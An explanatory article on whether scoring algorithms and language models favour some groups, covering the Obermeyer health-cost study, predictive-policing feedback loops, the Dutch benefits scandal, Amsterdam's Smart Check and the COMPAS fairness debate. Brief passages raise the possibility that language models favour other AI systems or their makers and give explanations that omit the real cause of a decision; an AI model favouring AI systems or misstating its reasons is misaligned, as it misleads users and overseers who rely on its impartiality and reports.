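# Do language models and decision algorithms favour some groups over others?

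## What does it mean for a machine to favour a group?

A machine favours a group when its decisions or advice come out better for that group's members because of who they are. Statistical scoring systems turn facts about a person into a number that courts, banks, welfare offices and employers act on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text, and people now use them to sort job applications, assess loan files and think through policy questions. Researchers have looked for favouritism by race, sex, nationality, speech and politics in both kinds of system. They have also begun to study whether language models favour other AI systems and the companies that make them.

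Many people would expect machines to show little favouritism. A machine has no relatives to place in jobs, no career to protect and no vote to cast, so it seems to lack the usual reasons for favouring one group over another.

### Who says machines are impartial

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to a chatbot called Diella and said it would help to fight corruption in public spending. DW reported his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, quotes the speech that Diella's avatar gave to lawmakers: "I have no personal ambition or interests either." Opposition members suspected that the government would use the program to hide graft, though they did not explain how.

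Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argued that an algorithm, unlike a person, has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". They attached the condition that the people who build the algorithm choose its goal and data well, and they called it naïve, even dangerous, to treat "algorithmic" as another word for "objective". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a similar case for AI arbiters in business disputes, where the parties may struggle to find a human whom both accept as neutral. It also concedes that AI systems are less free of personal bias than many would expect.

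Part of the appeal of algorithms comes from what people assume about motives. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), on language models as advisers, cites research by Li in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones. The paper also points to chatbots' encyclopedic tone, their frequent mention of "studies", and their lack of the visible race, sex or class that a human adviser has.

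How widely the public shares this trust depends a good deal on the question. In one survey described in the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), 54% of respondents said AI would make the fairer decision and 33% said a human would. Other studies in the review found the opposite, notably in criminal justice. People accept AI more readily for tasks that look like calculation or prediction than for moral or medical ones, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring and found that 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trusted it not much or not at all. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, according to a Rutgers survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence,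 but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

The belief has consequences even where only a minority holds it. The 2021 review also reports a study by Wang in which respondents were more willing to accept a discriminatory outcome when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

### How a machine without motives can still take sides

A decision-maker can favour a group without any motive to do so, which is why a machine's lack of motives doesn't show that it is impartial. If the mayor's cousin writes permit rules that favour the cousin's friends, a clerk with no stake in the result will still favour those friends by applying the rules to the letter.

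A machine can favour one group over another in at least three ways without any intention or opinion about them. The simplest is to repeat a pattern in its data. If police in a city have arrested members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct, a system that learns from arrest records will tend to rate that group as riskier.

A machine can also favour a group because someone has given it a role or made it a member of that group. Language models are built to follow a description of who they are supposed to be. If a user tells a model that it is a negotiator for one country, a supporter of one party, or a member of the blue team, its later answers may favour that side. This preference comes from the assignment, so a different assignment might reverse it.

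A machine may also favour the interests of whoever built or instructed it. Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). As of August 2026 the investigation was still open and had produced no indictments, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case is therefore no evidence that the chatbot favours anybody, but it shows why "the machine has no cousins" is a weak guarantee, because the people who choose its data, write its instructions and maintain its servers may have relatives to favour. The government now describes a more modest arrangement. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"), from its Media and Information Agency, says that technology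 will support every step of public purchasing but people will still make the decisions.

Whether a machine could have an interest of its own is a separate question. A scoring formula fairly clearly could not, since it only computes one quantity. Language models are a harder case, because their training rewards some outputs over others across an enormous range of situations, and developers cannot simply inspect the finished model to see which general tendencies they have instilled. The practical question is whether a model favours itself or other AI systems when nobody has told it to, and this can be asked without settling whether it has feelings or wants. But a model that prefers machine-written text might be responding to a familiar style, in which case the preference would be another pattern from the data rather than evidence of an interest of its own.

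These causes need different fixes. Better records may help with a skewed pattern in the data, but they will not help when a system has been instructed to promote its owner's products.

### How a statistical score is made

A scoring system is built from a table of data. Suppose a retailer wants to predict which applicants will make good shop managers. Each row of its table describes one person the firm hired, and the columns record what the firm knew about them when it hired them and how they later did.

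The retailer must now define "good" in terms that a computer can count, and it settles on "still in the job after two years". This definition is called the target outcome, and it affects which applicants rank highly. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force, where some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents. A force that sets arrests as the target will rank likely arrest-makers highly and, over time, employ more of them.

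Next the builders decide which columns the system may use as predictors. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, usually calculates a weight for each one from the past cases. If left-handed managers stayed as long as right-handed ones, the procedure gives handedness no weight. Suppose the retailer's formula gives 3 points for each year of experience, 10 for a management certificate, and minus 6 for a break in employment of more than six months. The builders test the formula on a hold-out set, which is past cases they left out of the fitting. Finally the firm picks a cut-off, say 30 points, and interviews everyone at or above it.

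An applicant with seven years' experience and the certificate scores 7 × 3 + 10 = 31 and gets an interview. Another applicant has the same experience and certificate but spent a year recovering from cancer. She loses 6 points for the break in employment, so she scores 25 and doesn't get an interview. The retailer's table has no column for health, but the break acts as a proxy for it, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a formula can leave out race and sex and still use a proxy for either.

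They also distinguish two things that people tend to call "the algorithm". The *screener* is the finished formula, which takes an applicant's data and returns a prediction. The *trainer* is the procedure that produced it. Once people have chosen the past cases, the target and the permitted predictors, the screener follows more or less mechanically, so partiality can enter mainly through those choices. It can also come from the history behind the data. A firm that has never hired women has no record of how women perform there, and the trainer cannot make up for the missing data.

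### How a language model is made

A language model learns from text rather than from a table of applicants, and nobody specifies a target such as "stays two years". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. The model receives the words so far in a text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to what actually came next. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage in the manner of the people who write such passages. If they habitually describe nurses as women and engineers as men, copying that habit improves the model's predictions, so it learns to do so.

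Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the outputs they like more probable. Many developers add written rules for how the assistant should behave. At this stage, a fairly small number of raters and rule writers have a large influence on what counts as a sensible or balanced reply.

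After that, a developer or a customer builds a product around the model. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model will normally write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A bank could use the system prompt to have the model recommend the bank's own savings accounts. The system prompt can change the model's answers without retraining, and users often never see it. Patterns from data therefore enter mainly in pretraining, assigned roles enter through the system prompt or the user's message, and the interests of a builder or client can enter through post-training, the system prompt or both.

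This makes partiality harder to trace in a language model than in a score. Kleinberg and colleagues hoped that investigators could inspect the stored data, the target and the formula, but outsiders can rarely do that with a leading language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent. Asking a model to explain its decision is not a dependable substitute, because its stated reasons can omit the detail that changed the result. So most researchers vary a model's inputs and record its outputs.

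### Bias as a measurement and bias as a wrong

A neutral sense of "bias" is more useful in this research than the everyday sense, which is an accusation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute, and distinguishes this from unfairness. Applied to groups, bias means that the output changes reliably and in one direction when a group attribute changes. An experiment can establish such a shift, but showing that it is wrong takes a further argument about what the decision is for and what people owe one another.

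A model can treat groups differently without being unfair, and the reverse is also possible. A medical model that suggests breast screening to women far more often than to men shows a large bias by sex, but few would object. The invented retailer's formula would give the same score to two applicants who differed only in a recorded disability, because it has no column for disability, yet it turns away people who were out of work because of illness.

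Kleinberg and colleagues describe a more troubling case. Suppose that some teachers write weaker recommendation letters for pupils of one race, whatever the pupils' ability. If a college lets its algorithm use race, the algorithm may detect that these pupils do better than their letters suggest and correct for it. The correction is a bias in the measured sense, because race changes the score, but its purpose is to undo an unfairness. It may also violate laws that restrict any use of race. There is no single agreed standard of fairness for judging the correction, since some reasonable standards for a score conflict with one another.

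### The paired audit

The basic tool for measuring bias is the paired audit, in which researchers submit two cases that differ only in one group cue and compare the decisions. Economists have long tested human employers this way, using matched fictitious CVs.

In an invented example, a researcher gives each of 1,000 CVs to a language model twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B. Each time, the researcher asks the model to answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate.

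| Result for the pair | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Yes to both versions | 300 |
| No to both versions | 640 |
| Yes only under the group A name | 40 |
| Yes only under the group B name | 20 |

The callback rate is 34% for group A and 32% for group B, a callback gap of two percentage points. Only the 60 CVs where the answers differed carry information about bias. Some of those differences are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But noise should favour each group about equally often, and a fair coin tossed 60 times would split 40 to 20 or more unevenly only a little over one time in a hundred. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the name made a difference.

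Real gaps are often roughly this size. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about religion, and it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

Paired audits have two weaknesses. A name can signal class or age as well as race, so swapping names may change more than one thing. And because the rest of the file stays fixed, the test misses any disadvantage that comes from information there. The retailer's formula would pass an audit that changed only the names, because it penalises illness through the employment history.

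If a manager sees 50 applicants from group B in a year, a two-point gap means one lost interview. If a system screens a million applicants from group B, the same gap means 20,000. The relative size of the gap matters too. Two points separate 34% from 32%, but they also separate 4% from 2%, where one group has half the other's chance. Human managers differ in which groups they favour, so an applicant whom one manager undervalues can try another firm. If both firms screen applicants with the same software, the applicant may be undervalued again for the same reason.

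It is disputed whether a tool would favour a group to the same degree at every firm that uses it. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, has argued in court that the effect of its tools could vary from one client to another. Job seekers suing it in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that its AI screening disadvantages people by race, age and disability, partly through proxies such as gaps in employment. In June 2026 a federal court in California let most of the claims go forward without deciding whether they are true, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*. That total covers all rejections, whether or not AI made them. If a gap of two percentage points applied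 to 1% of that many applications, it would change the outcome of 220,000 of them.

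## Why do statistical scoring systems treat groups differently?

A scoring formula can disadvantage a group through the outcome it predicts, the records it was built from, or the facts about a person that it uses.

### A formula that predicts the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be. Their sample contained 6,079 Black patients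 and 43,539 White patients.

Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, although the formula did not use race.

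The fault arose because the manufacturer had set the formula to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, since sick people need care and care costs money. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

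Two people may have equally bad diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month while the other can't get time off work to go. The second person's care costs less, so a formula that predicts cost accurately will give her a lower score, and making the forecast more accurate would not help her.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which a hospital can't know in advance.

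In a more practical test, the researchers trained new formulas on the hospital's data, still without race, and changed only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

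Developers may be able to catch a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that needed only 1,024 patient records to choose between cost and illness as the prediction target.

### Records that follow the patrols

Choosing a sensible target to predict does little good if the records of it are skewed. Police forces want to predict crime, but their files contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer came across. Predictive policing software uses those files to forecast where crime will happen next, and the force sends patrols there.

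Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police patrolled North more heavily last year, so the files hold 60 offences from North and 40 from South. The force has 100 patrol shifts a month, and officers record one offence per shift wherever they go. If the force divides the shifts in proportion to the records, officers will record 60 new offences in North and 40 in South each month. The ratio will stay at 60 to 40, and the records will never show that the districts have equal crime.

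Now suppose the force treats whichever district has more records as a hot spot and sends 80 of the 100 shifts there.

| Month | Shifts in North | Shifts in South | All records, North | All records, South | North's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

After three months, North appears to have three times as much crime as South. A commander who checked the forecast against new arrests would think it accurate, because officers make most of their arrests where the forecast sends them.

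Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of this loop. They represent the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day the force draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an offence, the force adds another ball of that colour. Let n be the number of balls a district has and λ the chance of finding an offence there. The chance that the next new ball belongs to district A is then

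n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

Where the officer is sent should depend only on the crime rates, λ, but it depends just as much on the old records, n. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of the officer's time depends on the starting records and on luck. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes to the second district practically every day, although an almost even split would match the crime rates.

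Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, but in the model they do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the offences officers find, in proportion to how often they visit. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district and 10% in the other, the force discards 90% of the offences they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. Districts with equal crime then add equal numbers of offences to the records. With this filter, the simulated forecasts moved close to the true rates. The filter assumes that officers who visit a district find crime there at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues admit is generous.

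Lum and Isaac had already tested the idea on real police records from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used a national health survey to estimate drug use and found it fairly even across the city, but drug arrests clustered in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large supplier, for every day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents. Estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts became more concentrated in the same places.

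Some readers objected that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the article had simplified its wording and that the data were a version of the department's crime reports. A bigger limitation is that the study simulated drug crime, which police mostly discover by looking for it, so the effect would probably be weaker for crimes that victims usually report.

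### Nationality as a sign of risk

Designers sometimes include group membership as an input to the formula. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began scoring childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. If an application scored high, the authorities suspended the family's payments and sent the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had raised the score.

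Rules and officials determined what happened next. The tax authorities had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of catching them. A missing signature was enough for them to reclaim everything a family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

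Amnesty International blames only part of this on the model. The citizenship input made some families more likely to face an investigation, and the rules made an investigation ruinous. Even if newcomers make more mistakes on Dutch forms, as a defender of the input might argue, the formula would still raise the score of every foreign applicant, including those who had filled in the form perfectly. The model also adjusted itself in response to new data, so it could fall into the same feedback loop as the policing software, because officials find more errors among the people they check more often.

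The Netherlands is not the only country to have done this. Benefit agencies in Denmark and France have used algorithms that assign more risk to people because of their nationality or low income, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the effect

Deleting nationality, race or sex from the data, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", can leave bias in the remaining data. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole formula that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences, which depend partly on how closely police have watched each group. The builders must either keep the skewed information or discard nearly all their data.

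A proxy can have a large effect on scores. Suppose a benefits office removes nationality from its scoring system but adds points for anyone who has had three or more addresses in five years. If 60% of recent immigrants and 20% of other people have moved that often, recent immigrants will get the extra points three times as often as other people. Removing address history as well may make little difference, because the fitting procedure can put more weight on another variable that differs between the groups, such as time in the current job.

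The Dutch government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism after the childcare scandal. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission gave the same warning about postcodes, education and income in its final report. Its example was DUO, the agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used risk profiles to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concludes that the system discriminated by race and by economic and social situation.

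Deleting attributes such as race or nationality doesn't fix a badly chosen target either, as the health formula showed. It can also make bias harder to correct or detect. A college that hides race from its algorithm cannot correct for the biased recommendation letters that Kleinberg and colleagues described, and an agency that keeps no record of nationality will struggle to tell whether its errors fall mainly on foreigners.

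### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out in 2019 to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which ones go to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so even a mistaken flag can harm an applicant. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It also gave its code to journalists and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains.

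The city had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. It compared the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, meaning that experts who re-examined the application saw no need for an investigation. Although the first version did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

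The city then reweighted the training data, so that past cases no longer counted equally when the model was fitted. Amsterdam gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. Traits common among non-Western applicants therefore became weaker signs that a file deserved investigation. On the old applications, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, said that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

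In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on consultants.

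Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for why the model flagged too many applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population, so the model's cut-off was probably too low. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and some of the change could be due to chance in a pilot this small.

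From the start, the model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighting to correct for nationality widened that gap. The city missed it because its bias tests did not include whether applicants had children.

### Whether people do better

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions had also shown bias. The city had tested them, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than men and foreigners. The first version of the model had the opposite bias, so it had not simply copied theirs. Lighthouse Reports judged that version more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, but judged the reweighted version fairer than them when the city tested it on old applications. The city could not repeat the comparison during the pilot because the model had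 taken over the caseworkers' screening.

In the health study, doctors made most of the final decisions about who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the formula's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

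PredPol's founders have defended their product in a similar way. According to The Markup (2021), they said data from Los Angeles showed that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was fair. Lum and Isaac point out that human analysts often work from the same police data.

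These comparisons suggest that removing the software would not necessarily restore fairness. A formula is also easier to correct than the judgment of hundreds of doctors. Researchers nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk patients by changing only what the model predicted. But in Amsterdam, a correction that worked on old cases failed on new ones, so an agency has to keep measuring how a model treats different groups after putting it into use.

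In May 2026, the State Commission called on Dutch agencies to halt data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's inquiry into profiling, argues in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works and that random checks are at least as effective.

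Amsterdam's figures give some reason to doubt this last claim. An advisory council that includes benefit recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, so 1,000 random checks would find about 30 frauds and investigate about 970 people who had not committed fraud. The city's existing investigations find no wrongdoing in more than half of cases, which is a much better rate, even allowing for their counting errors as well as fraud. But random checks spread the burden evenly, and they produce records unaffected by past suspicion, which an agency would need to test any later model properly.

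## Can one score be fair to every group at once?

Amsterdam judged its welfare model by how often it wrongly flagged people in each group. If the city had instead checked whether a flag was equally likely to be right for each group, it might have reached a different conclusion. In a 2016 dispute over American software called COMPAS, each side relied on a different one of these tests. Researchers then proved that no score can pass both tests, except in two special cases.

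### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer its questionnaire, and the software gives them a risk score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The maker, Northpointe, said the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Nobody has a record of every crime, so both sides tested that prediction against new arrests.

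For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
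| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. These percentages are false positive rates, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom a score flags. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the score fails to flag, was higher for White defendants (48%) than for Black defendants (28%). ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

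Northpointe replied that the reporters had compared the wrong rates. Among the people COMPAS had flagged, it found that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants had a new arrest. This measure, the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Other critics of ProPublica pointed to calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, regardless of group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, so a judge could read a score of 7 the same way for a Black defendant as for a White one.

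Both sides calculated correctly, but neither noticed an error in the data. ProPublica meant to follow everyone for two years. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had excluded people with a shorter follow-up only if they had no new arrest, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the PPV to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for White defendants, but doesn't change the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest. The correction therefore undermines Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

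### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was no accident. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves

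FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two terms are equal for both. The first term depends only on the base rate, so when base rates differ, the false positive rates have to differ too.

Suppose a score flags 70% of the reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 70% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

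| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Among people who will not reoffend, members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as members of group B. The designers could remove this gap only by creating another. If they let group B's false positive rate rise to 30%, the group would have 210 wrong flags and 210 correct ones, so a flag would be right only 50% of the time, compared with 70% in group A. If they instead cut group A's false positive rate to 12.9% and kept its PPV at 70%, the score would detect only 30% of group A's reoffenders. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off for COMPAS, which would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to match the White false positive rate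 while keeping predictive values equal.

The formula also shows roughly how much of ProPublica's gap came from base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants in its data. Overall, COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and detected 63% of reoffenders in that data. If it had matched both figures in each group, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so differing base rates account for most but not all of the gap.

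Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

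The two invented groups show why. If a score is calibrated, the probabilities it gives to the people in a group must add up to the number who reoffend. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else, both of which must be the same in each group. For group A, 500y + 500x = 500, so x = 1 − y. For group B, 300y + 700x = 300, so x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every reoffender is given a probability of 1 and everyone else a probability of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and the conflict would disappear. A score could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate, though it would be useless for telling people apart.

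### Whether error rates are the right thing to compare

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfairness, so they don't see the theorems as forcing a choice between good standards. They think a fair decision-maker should normally estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone.

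Suppose a county detains any defendant with at least a 25% chance of committing a violent crime, so it is willing to hold four people to prevent one such crime. In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. More Black defendants are therefore above the cut-off, including more who would not have gone on to offend. Their false positive rate is higher even though everyone faces the same rule. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to use cut-offs of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The county would then detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If offenders mostly harm people in their own community, Black residents would also suffer more of the resulting crime.

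Heavier policing can lower a group's false positive rate, and so make the score look fairer, without improving anyone's treatment. Suppose police begin arresting members of group A for minor drug offences, and bring in 500 extra people who get low scores, are released and do not reoffend. Group A still has 150 wrong flags, but it now has 1,000 people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%.

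These examples show that a gap in false positive rates is a bad test for double standards, but the gap can still matter. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 100 more days in custody, Black defendants in Broward County who were not going to reoffend would serve about 21 more days on average than White ones. This would be true whether the gap came from a double standard or a difference in base rates.

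Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticise Northpointe's side of the argument, because a calibrated score can hide deliberate discrimination. If Black applicants mostly lived in postcodes with high default rates, a bank that wanted to refuse them could ignore income and credit history and score everyone by postcode alone. The scores would be calibrated if Black and White residents of each postcode defaulted equally often, yet the bank would turn away Black applicants it would have accepted if it had looked at their finances.

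A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups but not for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex. Fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated every 7 alike would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, so an accurate score there depends on the person's sex, which many people would want to remove from the data.

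### Arrests are not offences

The case for a single cut-off assumes that a county knows how risky each defendant is, but the county has only arrest records, which depend partly on where police patrol. Suppose that half of each invented group reoffends, but police catch every reoffender in group A and only 60% of those in group B. The records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the table, although the groups behave identically. Some people in group B who are counted as wrongly flagged will have reoffended without being caught. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection and call such errors in the records perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair scoring.

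Arrest records probably exaggerate Black offending for drug crimes, since there is good evidence that police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same conduct. They may not do so for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied violent offences that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black one. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), but small for murder and rape.

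Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But about half of Tennessee's simple assaults with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a White offender. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The study leaves out crimes that police never heard about, so it can't establish the true rates either.

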